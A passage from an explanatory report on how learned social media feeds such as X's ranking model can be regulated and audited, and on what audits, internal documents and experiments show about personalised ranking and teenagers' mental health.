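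By 2025 those multipliers had been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran. The ranking model instead used the author's paid status as one input among many. Paid status might raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference, and Bekavac and Mayer could not tell which from the code. To find out, a researcher would have to score matching posts with the status switched on and off, which requires access to the model. An order to remove the boost would be hard to enforce, because nobody could say in advance whether the model gave one.

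The transformer that X published in 2026 goes further in the same direction. The 2023 system already ranked posts by predictions, although Lazzaroni described the change as one from counting real likes and replies to predicting them. The old model made its predictions from named features, and an auditor could at least ask about each one. In the new model, training determines which patterns in a person's past actions matter. Thickstun argues that decisions are therefore moving beyond what even the company's own engineers understand.

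The August release made part of X's system easier to understand by publishing the value function, which sets how much each response is worth. That function is now easier to read than it was in 2025, but the predictions it is applied to are harder to explain than they were in 2023. Anyone can see that copying a link counts for 40 likes, but not why the model predicts that a particular girl will copy a particular link. Because the weights are readable, they are a good target for regulation. A law could forbid platforms to give any weight to viewing time in minors' feeds, and an inspector could check the setting. The effect on the feed's content is much less certain, because new weights did little to change the spread of low-credibility posts in Li and Gao's simulation.

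Filtering has changed in a similar way. The 2025 code can remove or score posts using labels from Grok such as "spam" and "low quality", but X doesn't define them in the release. Publishing Grok's prompts and internal numbers would help, but a language model may label the same post differently on a second run, so an auditor would also need the labels X stored at the time. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's personal agent, which reports some web addresses as blocked by a "safety blocklist" that includes the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

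### What a regulator can forbid and prove

One difficulty, which spam filters and credit scores share to a lesser degree, is that no two users see the same list. A mother who complains that an app showed her daughter a run of dieting videos can't reproduce the list on her own phone, and the girl's feed will have changed by the time anyone investigates. The proof has to come from the company's log of what it showed her, or from a comparison across many users. A regulator also can't approve a single feed for everyone, as it might approve a television schedule. It can restrict what goes into the ranking, as California does with personal data, or limit what comes out on average, such as the share of dieting posts in the feeds of 15-year-olds.

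The system also keeps changing. Musk said in 2023 that Twitter would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public copy had received only two substantial updates by September 2025. In October 2026, two months after X published its weights, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported another change. X can also give different groups of users different settings as an experiment, so there may be no single algorithm to examine even on a given day. The 2025 code included an option, off by default, to add random noise to each person's weights every day.

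Advance approval, like that given to a drug by a medicines agency, would therefore go out of date within days. Past versions of a feed are also hard to study. Li and Gao had to reconstruct an older ranking system to study tweets from the 2024 election. A regulator who wants to prove what a feed did last spring needs a dated copy of the model and its settings, which the company will have kept only if it had a reason to. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that public releases match each version of the live system.

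A feed's behaviour comes from data as well as code, so two platforms could run identical software and recommend different things. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that he would want X's training data because a model that learns from biased data may be biased whatever else its designers consider. A feed could still favour dieting videos even if an inspector read every line of its code and found no rule promoting them.

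Banning an input does not reliably prevent its effect either. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), a study that used posts linked to survey respondents, attributes unequal treatment of demographic groups to the kinds of content the recommenders favor. Similarly, if a law barred a platform from using a girl's age or sex, her viewing history might still reveal both, and the model could respond to that history without being programmed to look for either.

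Responsibility is also harder to assign. A moderator who pins a post to the top of a subreddit has chosen that post, whereas engineers at X choose a goal and the model selects the posts that serve it. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the feed as wrongly treating outrage as a sign of interest. This could happen without anyone at X wanting angrier users, so a law that requires proof of intent would probably not cover it.

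Someone still chooses the goal that a learned feed pursues. Bekavac and Mayer argue that legal protections in the United States and the EU cover what users post and not the platform's own design, so an auditor who traced a harm to a ranking weight or a paid boost would have evidence of who shaped it. It is less clear how far American law accepts this distinction. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230, which shields services from most liability for other people's posts, covers algorithmic recommendations. It may be easier to establish what a company knew than what it intended. If its staff measured a harmful effect and left the goal unchanged, the company can't easily claim that the effect was a surprise.

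### What explanations can add

Even if nobody can read a model, software may be able to explain its output, including to users. *Behind the Feed* (2026) classifies the cues that social media apps give people about how their feeds work. X's newest such feature, a settings page called "Under the Hood", lets people who have posted at least ten times in a month download a file that lists any labels X has put on their account or posts. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) found that it adds little transparency and provides mostly aggregate figures in a raw data format. It also covers only limits on what people post, so a teenager who watches and never posts would learn nothing from it about why her feed shows her particular posts.

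A message such as "because you watched a video about running" comes closer to answering her question. But it can be true and still leave out most of the cause, and users can't check it. Much research on explanations for users measures whether people feel they understand a recommendation, so a pleasant but incorrect explanation could score well.

A more rigorous method is to change an input, run the model again and compare the predictions. Suppose a model gives a dieting video a 0.70 chance that the girl will watch it to the end, and three of the last 100 videos in her history were about dieting. Removing any one of the three lowers the prediction only to 0.69, because the other two carry the same information, but removing all three lowers it to 0.25. Testing one video at a time would therefore make it seem that none of them mattered much.

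The tester could find this only by trying the right combination, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three videos from 100. Grouping the videos by subject would make the search easy, but the tester would have to suspect dieting already. Methods like this work well for narrow questions, such as whether an author's paid status changes a post's score and by how much, but they are much worse at finding a problem nobody has thought of. They also require access to the model, so outside researchers can use them only if the platform cooperates or the law compels it to.

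Explaining one recommendation doesn't describe a whole feed. A single dieting video may be harmless, but hundreds of them over a month are a concern. Researchers can measure such patterns from outside by recording what a platform shows, but they can't learn the cause this way. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using outside tests to establish that a skew exists and the code to see where it might come from, whether the candidates, the weights or a paid boost.

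### How far the contrast holds

One large advantage of learned feeds is that their owners can measure their effects. A platform can try a change on 1 percent of its users and compare them with the rest a week later. Bekavac and Mayer cite a study in which Twitter's researchers found that the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. A volunteer moderator who bans posts about cutting calories has no good way to learn whether members then saw less of such material or went to find it in another subreddit.

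X's 2025 code can count the left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it serves in response to each request and log the totals with the viewer's ID. The logging is off by default, and according to a comment in the code, the political label doesn't affect recommendations. A company that can build this counter for politics can also build one for dieting posts shown to minors. A company may therefore understand the effects of its learned feed fairly well, if not why it selects particular posts, even though the feed is opaque to the public. Access to such measurements could be more useful to a regulator than the source code.

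Simple formulas aren't fully predictable either. Anyone could read Reddit's ranking formulas, but it took careful analysis to notice that the hot ranking ignored the proportion of downvotes and that the comment ranking buried good late comments. The formulas also only turn votes into an order, and the code doesn't explain why people vote as they do. The motives of r/fatpeoplehate's members were no easier to inspect than a neural network, although researchers could ask the members about them.

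Most large feeds now mix the two methods. X says it has removed "most heuristics" from its system, but its May 2026 notes still list written filters, including one for words the viewer has muted. Reddit combines votes and volunteer moderators with a learned home feed. Regulators can treat the parts differently. One screenshot is enough to prove that a platform broke a promise never to show a girl the words she has muted, but a regulator will need the logs to check a promise to show her less about dieting.

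## What do audits and internal documents show about young users' feeds?

Outsiders without access to a platform's logs have to reconstruct teenagers' feeds in other ways, and their results depend heavily on the method. Some of the companies' own research has also become public, mostly through a whistleblower and the press.

### Ways to study a closed feed

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers open accounts for invented people, make them follow a script, and record what the platform recommends. They can change one thing at a time, such as the declared age, and see whether the feed changes. This is a good way to test how an algorithm responds, but it reveals little about what real teenagers see. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. It also notes that the scripted behaviour is often unrealistic. *The DSA's Blind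 Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, gave each account a single interest and collected most of its data over ten days in one location. (The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms.) Real adolescents have several interests, and TikTok may treat a new account differently from one with years of history. Most earlier audits also used TikTok's website, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which developed a way to test the phone app instead.

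Researchers can also ask real users to donate their viewing records, which TikTok lets people download. These records show what appeared in a real person's feed, but researchers can't rerun the same period with a different age or different habits to see what caused it. Volunteers may also differ from other users. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real users' data which found that TikTok personalised 30 to 50 percent of what it showed them, and that likes and follows had the most effect. The downloads can be incomplete. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) found that 10 to 15 percent of the videos its test accounts had watched were missing from their exported histories. Screen recordings avoid this problem, but someone has to watch them and classify the posts, which keeps samples small.

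Surveys reach many more young people and can record how a post made them feel. But they rely on memory, and a child often can't say why a post appeared. When the Harris Institute polled 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 in France for Amnesty, 64 percent of the 13- to 15-year-olds didn't know that platforms personalise what they show. Results also depend on who answers. *AutoLike* cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating disorder centre for children and adolescents, in which 43 percent said the app had served them unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle. The figure can't be applied to teenagers in general, because the patients' past viewing may have led the algorithm to show them such videos.

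Platforms often object to how researchers define harm. *Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorder content* (2025) is a survey of children about what they had seen on six platforms, conducted by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. Newswav's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* reports that 68 percent of respondents with low wellbeing had seen high-risk posts within a week. TikTok replied that the study "generalises health and wellness content as inherently risky". That objection is hard to reconcile with categories such as "content that shows self-harm", though nobody can check whether a post that a child remembers as promoting eating disorders did.

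### Accounts that only scroll

The feed of an account used only for scrolling should depend mainly on the account's declared age, its location and what is popular. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) opened ten new accounts, four each on TikTok and YouTube and two on Instagram. They registered half with an age of 13 and half with an age of 18. On each account they played 300 videos for about 20 seconds apiece, which took 90 to 120 minutes, and skipped any that weren't in English. They also ran searches on four of the accounts.

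The researchers judged between 7.83 and 15 percent of the videos shown to the 13-year-old accounts harmful, against 4.67 to 8.33 percent for the 18-year-old accounts. A platform that believes a user is 13 ought to show them less of this material than it shows an adult. The 13-year-old account that only scrolled on YouTube was shown its first harmful video after about three minutes. Most of the harmful videos were mild, such as a comedian joking about political revolutions, and none shown to this YouTube account received the highest severity rating.

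The difference between the ages is also less certain than it looks, because the audit had only one account for each combination of platform, age and behaviour. Among the YouTube accounts that only scrolled, the 13-year-old's rate was nearly twice the 18-year-old's (15 against 8.17 percent), but among those that also searched, the rates were 8 and 8.33 percent. On TikTok the gap for accounts that only scrolled was 7.83 against 5.67 percent, or about six videos in 300, which could easily be chance. Some of the published percentages are too small to represent even one video in 300, so it isn't clear how many videos each figure is based on. The researchers also chose YouTube's least restrictive parental settings for the 13-year-olds. Some parents would do the same, but the results are weak evidence about children whose parents choose stricter ones.

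*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) used 36 accounts, three for each combination of country (France, Italy or Sweden) and declared age (13, 16, 19 or 40). The accounts scrolled through TikTok's website for five days per country around New Year 2026, and for another five days in April, when they also ran searches. The audit collected 36,971 videos, too many to label by hand, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a sample of about 5,200. On a test set of 300 videos, the model's agreement with native speakers was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages should be treated with caution.

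In the winter round, Gemini classed about a quarter of the videos shown to 13-year-olds as harmful: 24.5 percent in France, 27.9 percent in Italy and 23.7 percent in Sweden. For 19-year-olds, the figures were 22.5, 48.6 and 38.4 percent. The younger group's share was thus similar in France and much lower in Italy and Sweden, the opposite of what Eltaher and colleagues found. The difference may be partly due to what each audit counted. Saffari and Pierri included sexually suggestive videos, alcohol and gambling, which TikTok allows adults to see. Younger accounts in Italy and Sweden got less of this material, so TikTok's age limits seem to have had some effect. But they did not get less of the material that TikTok prohibits for everyone, which made up 15.1 percent of the videos shown to Swedish 13-year-olds, the highest share of any group.

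In April the accounts also searched for 21 terms in the local language, such as those for "casino", "tobacco" and "restrictive diets". Between 35 and 56 percent of the results were harmful, which is unsurprising given the search terms. It is more troubling that 13-year-olds got nearly as much adult-only material from their searches as 40-year-olds did, with no visible warning.

After the searches, the feeds returned to roughly their earlier state, and Saffari and Pierri conclude that search was the main route to harmful videos. The script may partly explain this result, because the accounts waited only half a second to a second between scrolls, which gave TikTok almost no viewing time to learn from. The results also differed a lot between the two rounds. Before searching in April, French and Swedish accounts aged 13 and 16 had harm rates of only 9 to 19 percent. Saffari and Pierri describe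 their findings as upper bounds on what the algorithm can serve under simple rules, not estimates of what real users see.

### Accounts that show an interest

*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites a 2021 test with more than 100 automated accounts, which found that viewing time plays a central role in TikTok's recommendations. An account that lingers on one subject should therefore get a very different feed from one that scrolls past everything.

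Amnesty tested TikTok's feed in July and August 2025 with three accounts registered as 13-year-olds in France, two as girls and one as a boy. A researcher watched any video about sadness or mental health twice, skipped the rest, and recorded the screen for three to four hours. Within 20 minutes, nearly all the videos were about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Within three hours, TikTok had shown all three accounts posts that expressed suicidal thoughts.

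Few teenagers would follow such a rule so strictly, and Amnesty doesn't present its script as typical. A second test used 12 automated accounts, also registered as 13-year-olds, to measure the response more precisely. The researchers copied the first 150 videos from one manually run account's viewing history onto some new accounts and up to 393 onto others. For comparison, they used other accounts to watch only harmless videos. After waiting 30 minutes, they collected at least 201 recommendations per account without watching or skipping any, so that collecting them would not change the feed.

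When sad or depressive videos made up 4.9 percent of the account's viewing history, they made up almost 13 percent of its recommendations. At 7.6 percent of the history, they made up 16 percent. Watching videos about self-harm had a weaker effect on recommendations. Amnesty concludes that TikTok multiplies the sad content a child shows interest in, but the two percentages aren't quite comparable. The account had watched the sad videos nearly twice through and skipped videos on unrelated subjects, so sad videos were a larger share of its viewing time than of its history. Some would have appeared anyway, since all three manual accounts were shown sad videos in their first five minutes. The safer conclusion is that TikTok gave the accounts more of what they watched, even when the videos were about despair and the declared age was 13.

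TikTok did not respond to the findings before Amnesty published them. In its 2024 risk assessment under the DSA, the company had acknowledged that "concentrated content" about subjects such as extreme dieting could affect younger users' mental wellbeing, and said it used "dispersion techniques" to break it up. Three accounts are too few to measure how often these techniques fail, but they show that the techniques do not reliably work for the users they are meant to protect, such as a 13-year-old who keeps rewatching sad videos.

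For *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), Molly Rose Foundation researchers used accounts registered to a 15-year-old British girl to look up posts about suicide, self-harm and depression from November 2024 to March 2025. They then watched short videos the platforms recommended in May and June, 300 on Instagram and 342 on TikTok. They classed 97 percent of the Instagram videos and 96 percent of the TikTok videos as likely to be harmful.

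A TikTok spokesperson told Euronews that the findings "don't reflect the real experience of people on our platform", and Meta called the method "limited" (Galvin, 2025, *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens*). The criticism has some merit, because the accounts had been used for months to look for this material, and the foundation says it did not try to mimic a typical teenager. Its definition of harm also covers videos of intense misery that may be harmless individually but worrying in large numbers. According to Amnesty, Molly Russell, the girl the foundation is named after, viewed 16,000 Instagram posts in her last six months, and roughly 13 percent of them related to suicide, depression or self-harm. That share is far below 97 percent, but it amounts to about 2,000 posts.

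The objections don't account for the worst videos, however. About 8 percent of the videos on each platform, or roughly 25 in each test, promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, and those would count even under a narrower definition. TikTok's spokesperson also said that the company proactively removes 99 percent of content that breaks its rules. Even if that is right, the remaining 1 percent of a vast supply could fill one girl's feed if the algorithm has learned to find it for her.

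Meta pointed to Instagram's Teen Accounts, which restrict sensitive content by default. In 2023, before these accounts existed, the foundation had found 99 percent of recommended Instagram videos harmful, so the improvement was slight. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* reports on five new Teen Accounts that members of a youth campaign group tested over two weeks. Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five, and content about body image and disordered eating to four. Five accounts run by campaigners are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but default protections should not fail on all five.

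### The Haugen documents

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook's head of research correctly replied that the figure covered only girls who had reported body image issues (Raychoudhury, 2021, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*). Among those girls, 22 percent said Instagram made the issues better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. The misleading wording was Facebook's own, and the Journal had told its readers that the slide summarised research about girls "who experience the issues".

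The Journal also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent in Britain and 6 percent in the United States traced them to Instagram. The survey had 1,309 British and 1,296 American respondents. According to Facebook (2019), an internal presentation that the company later released with notes, only 16 of them said they had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. Facebook put this at about 1 percent of everyone surveyed. That figure doesn't contradict the Journal, which had made clear that its percentages covered only teenagers with suicidal thoughts. But the original research did contain an error. According to the notes, the calculation left out people who had experienced problems and said none of them began on Instagram, which roughly doubled the estimates.

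Facebook adds in its notes that the survey sample was not random and that the focus groups consisted of 40 teenagers recruited because they had had bad experiences. It says repeatedly that the research cannot establish cause. That seems fair, but it also weakens the company's defence. Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram made things better than worse, but girls' own reports can't prove that Instagram helps them if they can't prove that it hurts them.

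The surveys asked about Instagram as a whole and did not record what was in anyone's feed, so they reveal little about recommendations. Internal documents have since become evidence in court as well. In New Mexico's case against Meta, state officials relied on the company's internal knowledge and outside warnings to argue that it had knowingly exposed children to harmful content (Common Dreams). Lawyers can quote as selectively as journalists, although a trial gives the company a chance to answer with the rest of the document. (The outcomes of these cases come later.)

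### Meta's study of what teenagers saw

A later study by Meta did connect teenagers' feelings to the posts they saw. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes the internal document, and 段智恆 reports the main figures from the Reuters story for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. It then sampled the posts they had viewed over three months.

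Meta classed 10.5 percent of the posts seen by the 223 who often felt bad as "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3 percent for the others. The category included prominent display of the chest, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgments about body types, and content about disordered eating or negative body image. Posts that Meta classed as mature themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up another 27 percent of what the first group saw, nearly twice the share for the others.

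This research is better evidence about real feeds than any of the audits because it did not rely on fictional teenagers or scripts. Meta also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But the category is broad, and people would disagree about whether much of it is harmful. Instagram did not ban these posts, although parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta the posts could harm young users. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone responded that the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its products safer.

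Meta's researchers cautioned that they had found a correlation and that some of the teenagers might have looked for such posts. The published figures also don't separate recommended posts from posts by accounts the teenagers followed. A girl who already feels bad about her body may linger on pictures of other people's bodies, and Amnesty's test, though it was on TikTok, suggests how a feed could respond. Meta could investigate this by showing fewer such posts to a randomly chosen half of the unhappier group and asking everyone again three months later.

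## Does personalised ranking harm young people?

Meta's study did not establish whether the posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers sought out the posts. The same uncertainty affects most research on young people and social media. People arguing about the law also tend to treat three questions as one: whether social media harms minors, whether personalised ranking adds to the harm, and whether turning the ranking off helps. A group chat can make a 15-year-old miserable without any ranking. Turning off ranking may be too late to help her if a feed has already introduced her to extreme dieting. Laws on feeds restrict ranking, but researchers have studied it far less than social media use as a whole.

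### How heavy users differ

Two American reports from 2023 form the background to much of the legislation. In May the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media that found "ample indicators" of a "profound risk of harm" to young people's mental health. It also described benefits, including friendships and support for minority teenagers. In December the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The two reports can be reconciled, since a product can be dangerous for some children and have little effect on the average.

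The main evidence for harm is that teenagers who use social media a lot tend to be less happy. *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to bar under-16s from having accounts, lists several large studies.

| Who took part | Daily use | Difference from lighter users |
|---|---|---|
| 6,595 adolescents | More than 3 hours | Double the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety |
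| 10,904 British 14-year-olds | 3 to 5 hours | Depressive symptoms up 26% for girls, 21% for boys |
| The same 14-year-olds | More than 5 hours | Depressive symptoms up 50% for girls, 35% for boys |
| 221,096 adolescents in two countries | 3 hours | 28% more likely to report low wellbeing |
| The same adolescents | More than 5 hours | 64% more likely to report low wellbeing |

The committee puts American adolescents' average use in 2024 at 4.8 hours a day, so three hours is no longer unusual, and many of the teenagers these studies call heavy users are typical. However, some people who spend about an hour a day on social media may have better mental health than people who don't use it at all.

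Across all users, social media use is only weakly correlated with lower wellbeing. The committee reports that the psychologist Amy Orben put the correlation at 0.10 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring those figures shows that only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in wellbeing goes along with differences in use. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski had compared the effect to that of eating potatoes, although that study covered every kind of screen, including television.

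The committee replies that the correlation between lead exposure and children's IQ is 0.11, and that governments ran a public health campaign against lead. This is a good reason to think that a correlation of 0.1 can be large enough to matter. But it doesn't help establish that social media is the cause, and the case against lead never depended on the correlation alone.

Studies that follow the same children over time are more informative. Nagata and colleagues (2025) used data on nearly 12,000 American children who were nine or ten at the start. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), the American Academy of Pediatrics stresses that increases in these children's social media use predicted later increases in depressive symptoms. Increases in symptoms did not predict later increases in use, which counts against the explanation that unhappy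 children use social media more. However, the link was weak, with standardised coefficients below 0.1, and something else in a child's life could have caused both changes.

Teenagers' own accounts are mixed. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, about one in five said social media harms their mental health, with girls saying so more often than boys, and 45 percent said it hurt the amount of sleep they got. But 74 percent said it made them feel more connected to what was going on in their friends' lives. Lost sleep seems the easiest harm to believe, because scrolling after midnight takes time away from sleep, and that would be harmful whatever they were watching.

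### Why it is hard to show a cause

Children choose how much to use social media. A girl who has just fallen out with her friends may spend her evenings on TikTok because she is lonely, and a survey will then record her as an unhappy heavy user. Researchers can adjust for things they have measured, such as family income or earlier symptoms, but they probably haven't measured the quarrel.

Hours are also a crude measure. Surveys of screen time count an hour of messaging a cousin the same as an hour of watching dieting videos, and they rely on children's guesses. Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, similarly complain that research has concentrated on screen time and paid little attention to what curated feeds contain. If some uses help and others harm, a study that combines them could find an average effect near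 zero even if both effects are large.

The platforms hold the records that would distinguish these uses, so outsiders usually depend on data that users donate. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (2026), on TikTok and eating disorders, describes a study by Griffiths and colleagues that used a month of each participant's records. The paper suggests collecting the same data from people who have just joined TikTok, to see how the algorithm responds before it has much data on them. Combined with regular questions about mood, such records could show whether a run of dieting videos comes before or after a week of low mood.

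Experiments deal with self-selection by leaving who uses social media to chance. In one natural experiment, researchers used the fact that Facebook reached American college campuses at different times to compare students who had it with students who didn't yet. They found that mental health got worse where it arrived. The design was strong, but Facebook in 2004 had no personalised feed of short videos, and the study covered college students rather than young teenagers.

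In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 US election. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who deactivated it for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04. A gain of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect is probably real but certainly small, and the participants were adults.

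### Haidt and Odgers

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that social media and smartphones are a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. He starts from the timing, because the decline came in the years when teenagers replaced flip phones with smartphones. According to figures in the Assembly committee's analysis, the rate of depression among American teenagers rose by roughly 150 percent between 2010 and 2021, and by 2020 hospitals were admitting girls aged 10 to 14 for self-harm at three times the 2010 rate. Several other Western countries saw similar trends. Haidt and colleagues also list 24 experiments and natural experiments, 19 of which found significant evidence of harm.

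Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replies that the data show correlation at most. In a 2024 review of the book for *Nature*, she wrote that the many researchers who had looked for large effects had mostly found small, mixed or no associations, and that young people who already have problems use these platforms more, or differently. She pointed to other possible causes of the American trend, including economic hardship, the opioid epidemic and access to guns. She worries that blaming phones will distract from care for children who need it.

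The results of Nagata and colleagues count against the claim that distress comes first, at least among preteens. But the small effects found in experiments are a serious problem for Haidt. Suppose that distress among teenagers follows a bell curve, and that the 8 percent above a fixed threshold are depressed. If everyone's distress rises by 0.06 standard deviations, the reverse of the effect Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, the share who are depressed rises to about 9 percent. For that share to rise by 150 percent, to 20 percent, everyone's distress would have to rise by about 0.56 standard deviations, more than nine times as much.

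Haidt reasonably replies that these experiments remove one person from a network that everyone else still uses. A girl who quits alone may miss party invitations, but if her whole class quit, they might go back to meeting in person. Having adults leave Facebook for six weeks also can't undo or measure the effects of five years of childhood with Instagram. So the true effect on teenagers could be much larger than 0.06. This explains why the evidence might have missed a large effect, but it doesn't show that there is one.

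Counting studies doesn't resolve the dispute either. A count of 19 out of 24 gives a week-long test on 100 students the same weight as a trial with thousands of people, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Even if Haidt is right about social media, a law on feeds may not address the cause, which could be the loss of time with friends, public counts of likes or messages from strangers, none of which requires a learned feed.

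### The word "addiction"

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR, lists an addiction to social media, although both include gambling disorder. Psychologists who study the problem often call it "problematic use". They measure it with questionnaires about, for instance, whether someone has tried to cut down and failed, or uses social media to forget personal problems.

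*Bonsai* (2025), a paper on a system that lets people design their own feeds, cites an estimate that about one in four people worldwide show signs of problematic or addictive use. Such estimates depend heavily on how many symptoms a person must report and how often, and a stricter cut-off gives a much lower number. The estimate therefore doesn't show that a quarter of people have an addiction comparable to alcoholism.

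People who defend the word "addiction" point out that many teenagers want to stop and can't. According to the Senate committee's analysis, many young people know social media is bad for them but feel unable to quit, and 21 percent of American teenagers say they use TikTok "almost constantly". Critics can fairly answer that frequent use is not a disorder. A girl who checks her messages forty times a day may be organising a birthday, and calling her an addict could make her more anxious without helping a boy who hasn't slept properly in weeks. It seems better to ask whether the use disrupts sleep, school or friendships, and whether the child has tried to cut down.

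California's legal definition of an "addictive feed" doesn't require compulsion, but AB 1709 also defines an "addictive feature" as one that is meant to maximise engagement and "foreseeably leads to compulsive use". Applying the second definition to a real app would require evidence about users' behaviour, and most of that evidence covers only social media as a whole.

Four states have sued Meta, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children and lied about the risks. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in the case in Oakland in August 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*). A court can consider what Meta intended and disclosed even if psychiatrists never agree on a diagnosis.

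### What ranking might add

The Senate committee's analysis quotes another committee's view that algorithmic feeds are the "biggest and most central" of the features that encourage excessive use. Few studies test this directly, because ordinary Instagram users get ranking, notifications and likes together. Still, ranking could plausibly make things worse in at least two ways.

Personalised ranking could keep young people on the app for longer. A feed of posts from accounts a girl follows runs out when she has read everything new, which gives her a reason to stop, but a ranked feed that draws on billions of posts doesn't run out. Ranking could also change what she sees. Audits using test accounts found that TikTok gave them more of what they lingered on, including videos about despair. A girl with an eating disorder might linger on posts that make it worse, and then be shown more of them.

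*Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (2026) interviewed 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19, who brought screenshots of their TikTok "For You" and Instagram "Explore" pages. The participants described feeds that reinforced what they engaged with and a loop between their mood and their recommendations. Most understood how the algorithm worked but felt they had little control over it. Winstone and colleagues also used screenshots to interview 27 British people of the same ages, possibly the same people, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

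The interview evidence is strongest on body image. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (2025), young people in the UK who had experienced eating disorders said that TikTok's personalised feed led them into echo chambers of eating disorder content, which some felt had made their symptoms worse. These are perceptions, and people who are ill may also look for such videos themselves. But interviewees can describe how it felt to try to recover while the app kept offering the same material, which an outside audit would not show.

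*TikTok and Eating Disorders* (2026), a review, finds consistent evidence across content analyses, experiments and interviews that recommendations may preferentially expose vulnerable users to harmful content, and that engaging with it is associated with worse outcomes. Studies following people over time are still scarce, according to the review, which does not present TikTok as uniquely harmful. That seems about right. The case that ranking harms some vulnerable teenagers is fairly good, but it is much weaker for the average teenager.

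### Experiments that turn ranking off

The most direct test is to take ranking away from a randomly chosen group. Guess and colleagues did this with consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes*, 2023). Some users kept the default ranking and others got a chronological feed. The chronological group was less active and spent substantially less time on the platforms. *Bonsai* reports that time fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram.

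With chronological feeds, people on both platforms saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although people on Facebook also saw less uncivil content and fewer slurs. Meta's ranking had evidently been demoting some bad material. If the same applied to posts about self-harm, a chronological feed could protect a girl from strangers' videos while showing her more of what a troubled friend posts. Guess and colleagues studied politics, so their results can't show whether this happens.

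Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured wellbeing in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked "For you" tab or the chronological "Following" tab, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people, about three quarters of whom had already been using the ranked feed. The researchers didn't need X's help because it already offered both tabs.

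Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised a combined measure of their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered it by 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been chance. Neither switch significantly affected their life satisfaction.

That result is weaker evidence in X's favour than it seems. The margin of error on the 0.06 fall in engagement was also about 0.06. If the estimate for wellbeing was similarly precise, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement as large as the one Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook altogether. About 15 percent of participants also said they hadn't kept to the assigned feed most of the time, which would make any effect look smaller.

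The political results may matter more for teenagers than the subject suggests. People who switched the ranked feed on moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but people who switched it off didn't move back. The likely reason, according to Gauthier and colleagues, is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists and they kept following them afterwards, so those accounts' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. Similarly, if a girl followed twenty dieting accounts through recommendations, turning off ranking would stop new suggestions, but posts from those accounts would keep appearing until she unfollowed them.

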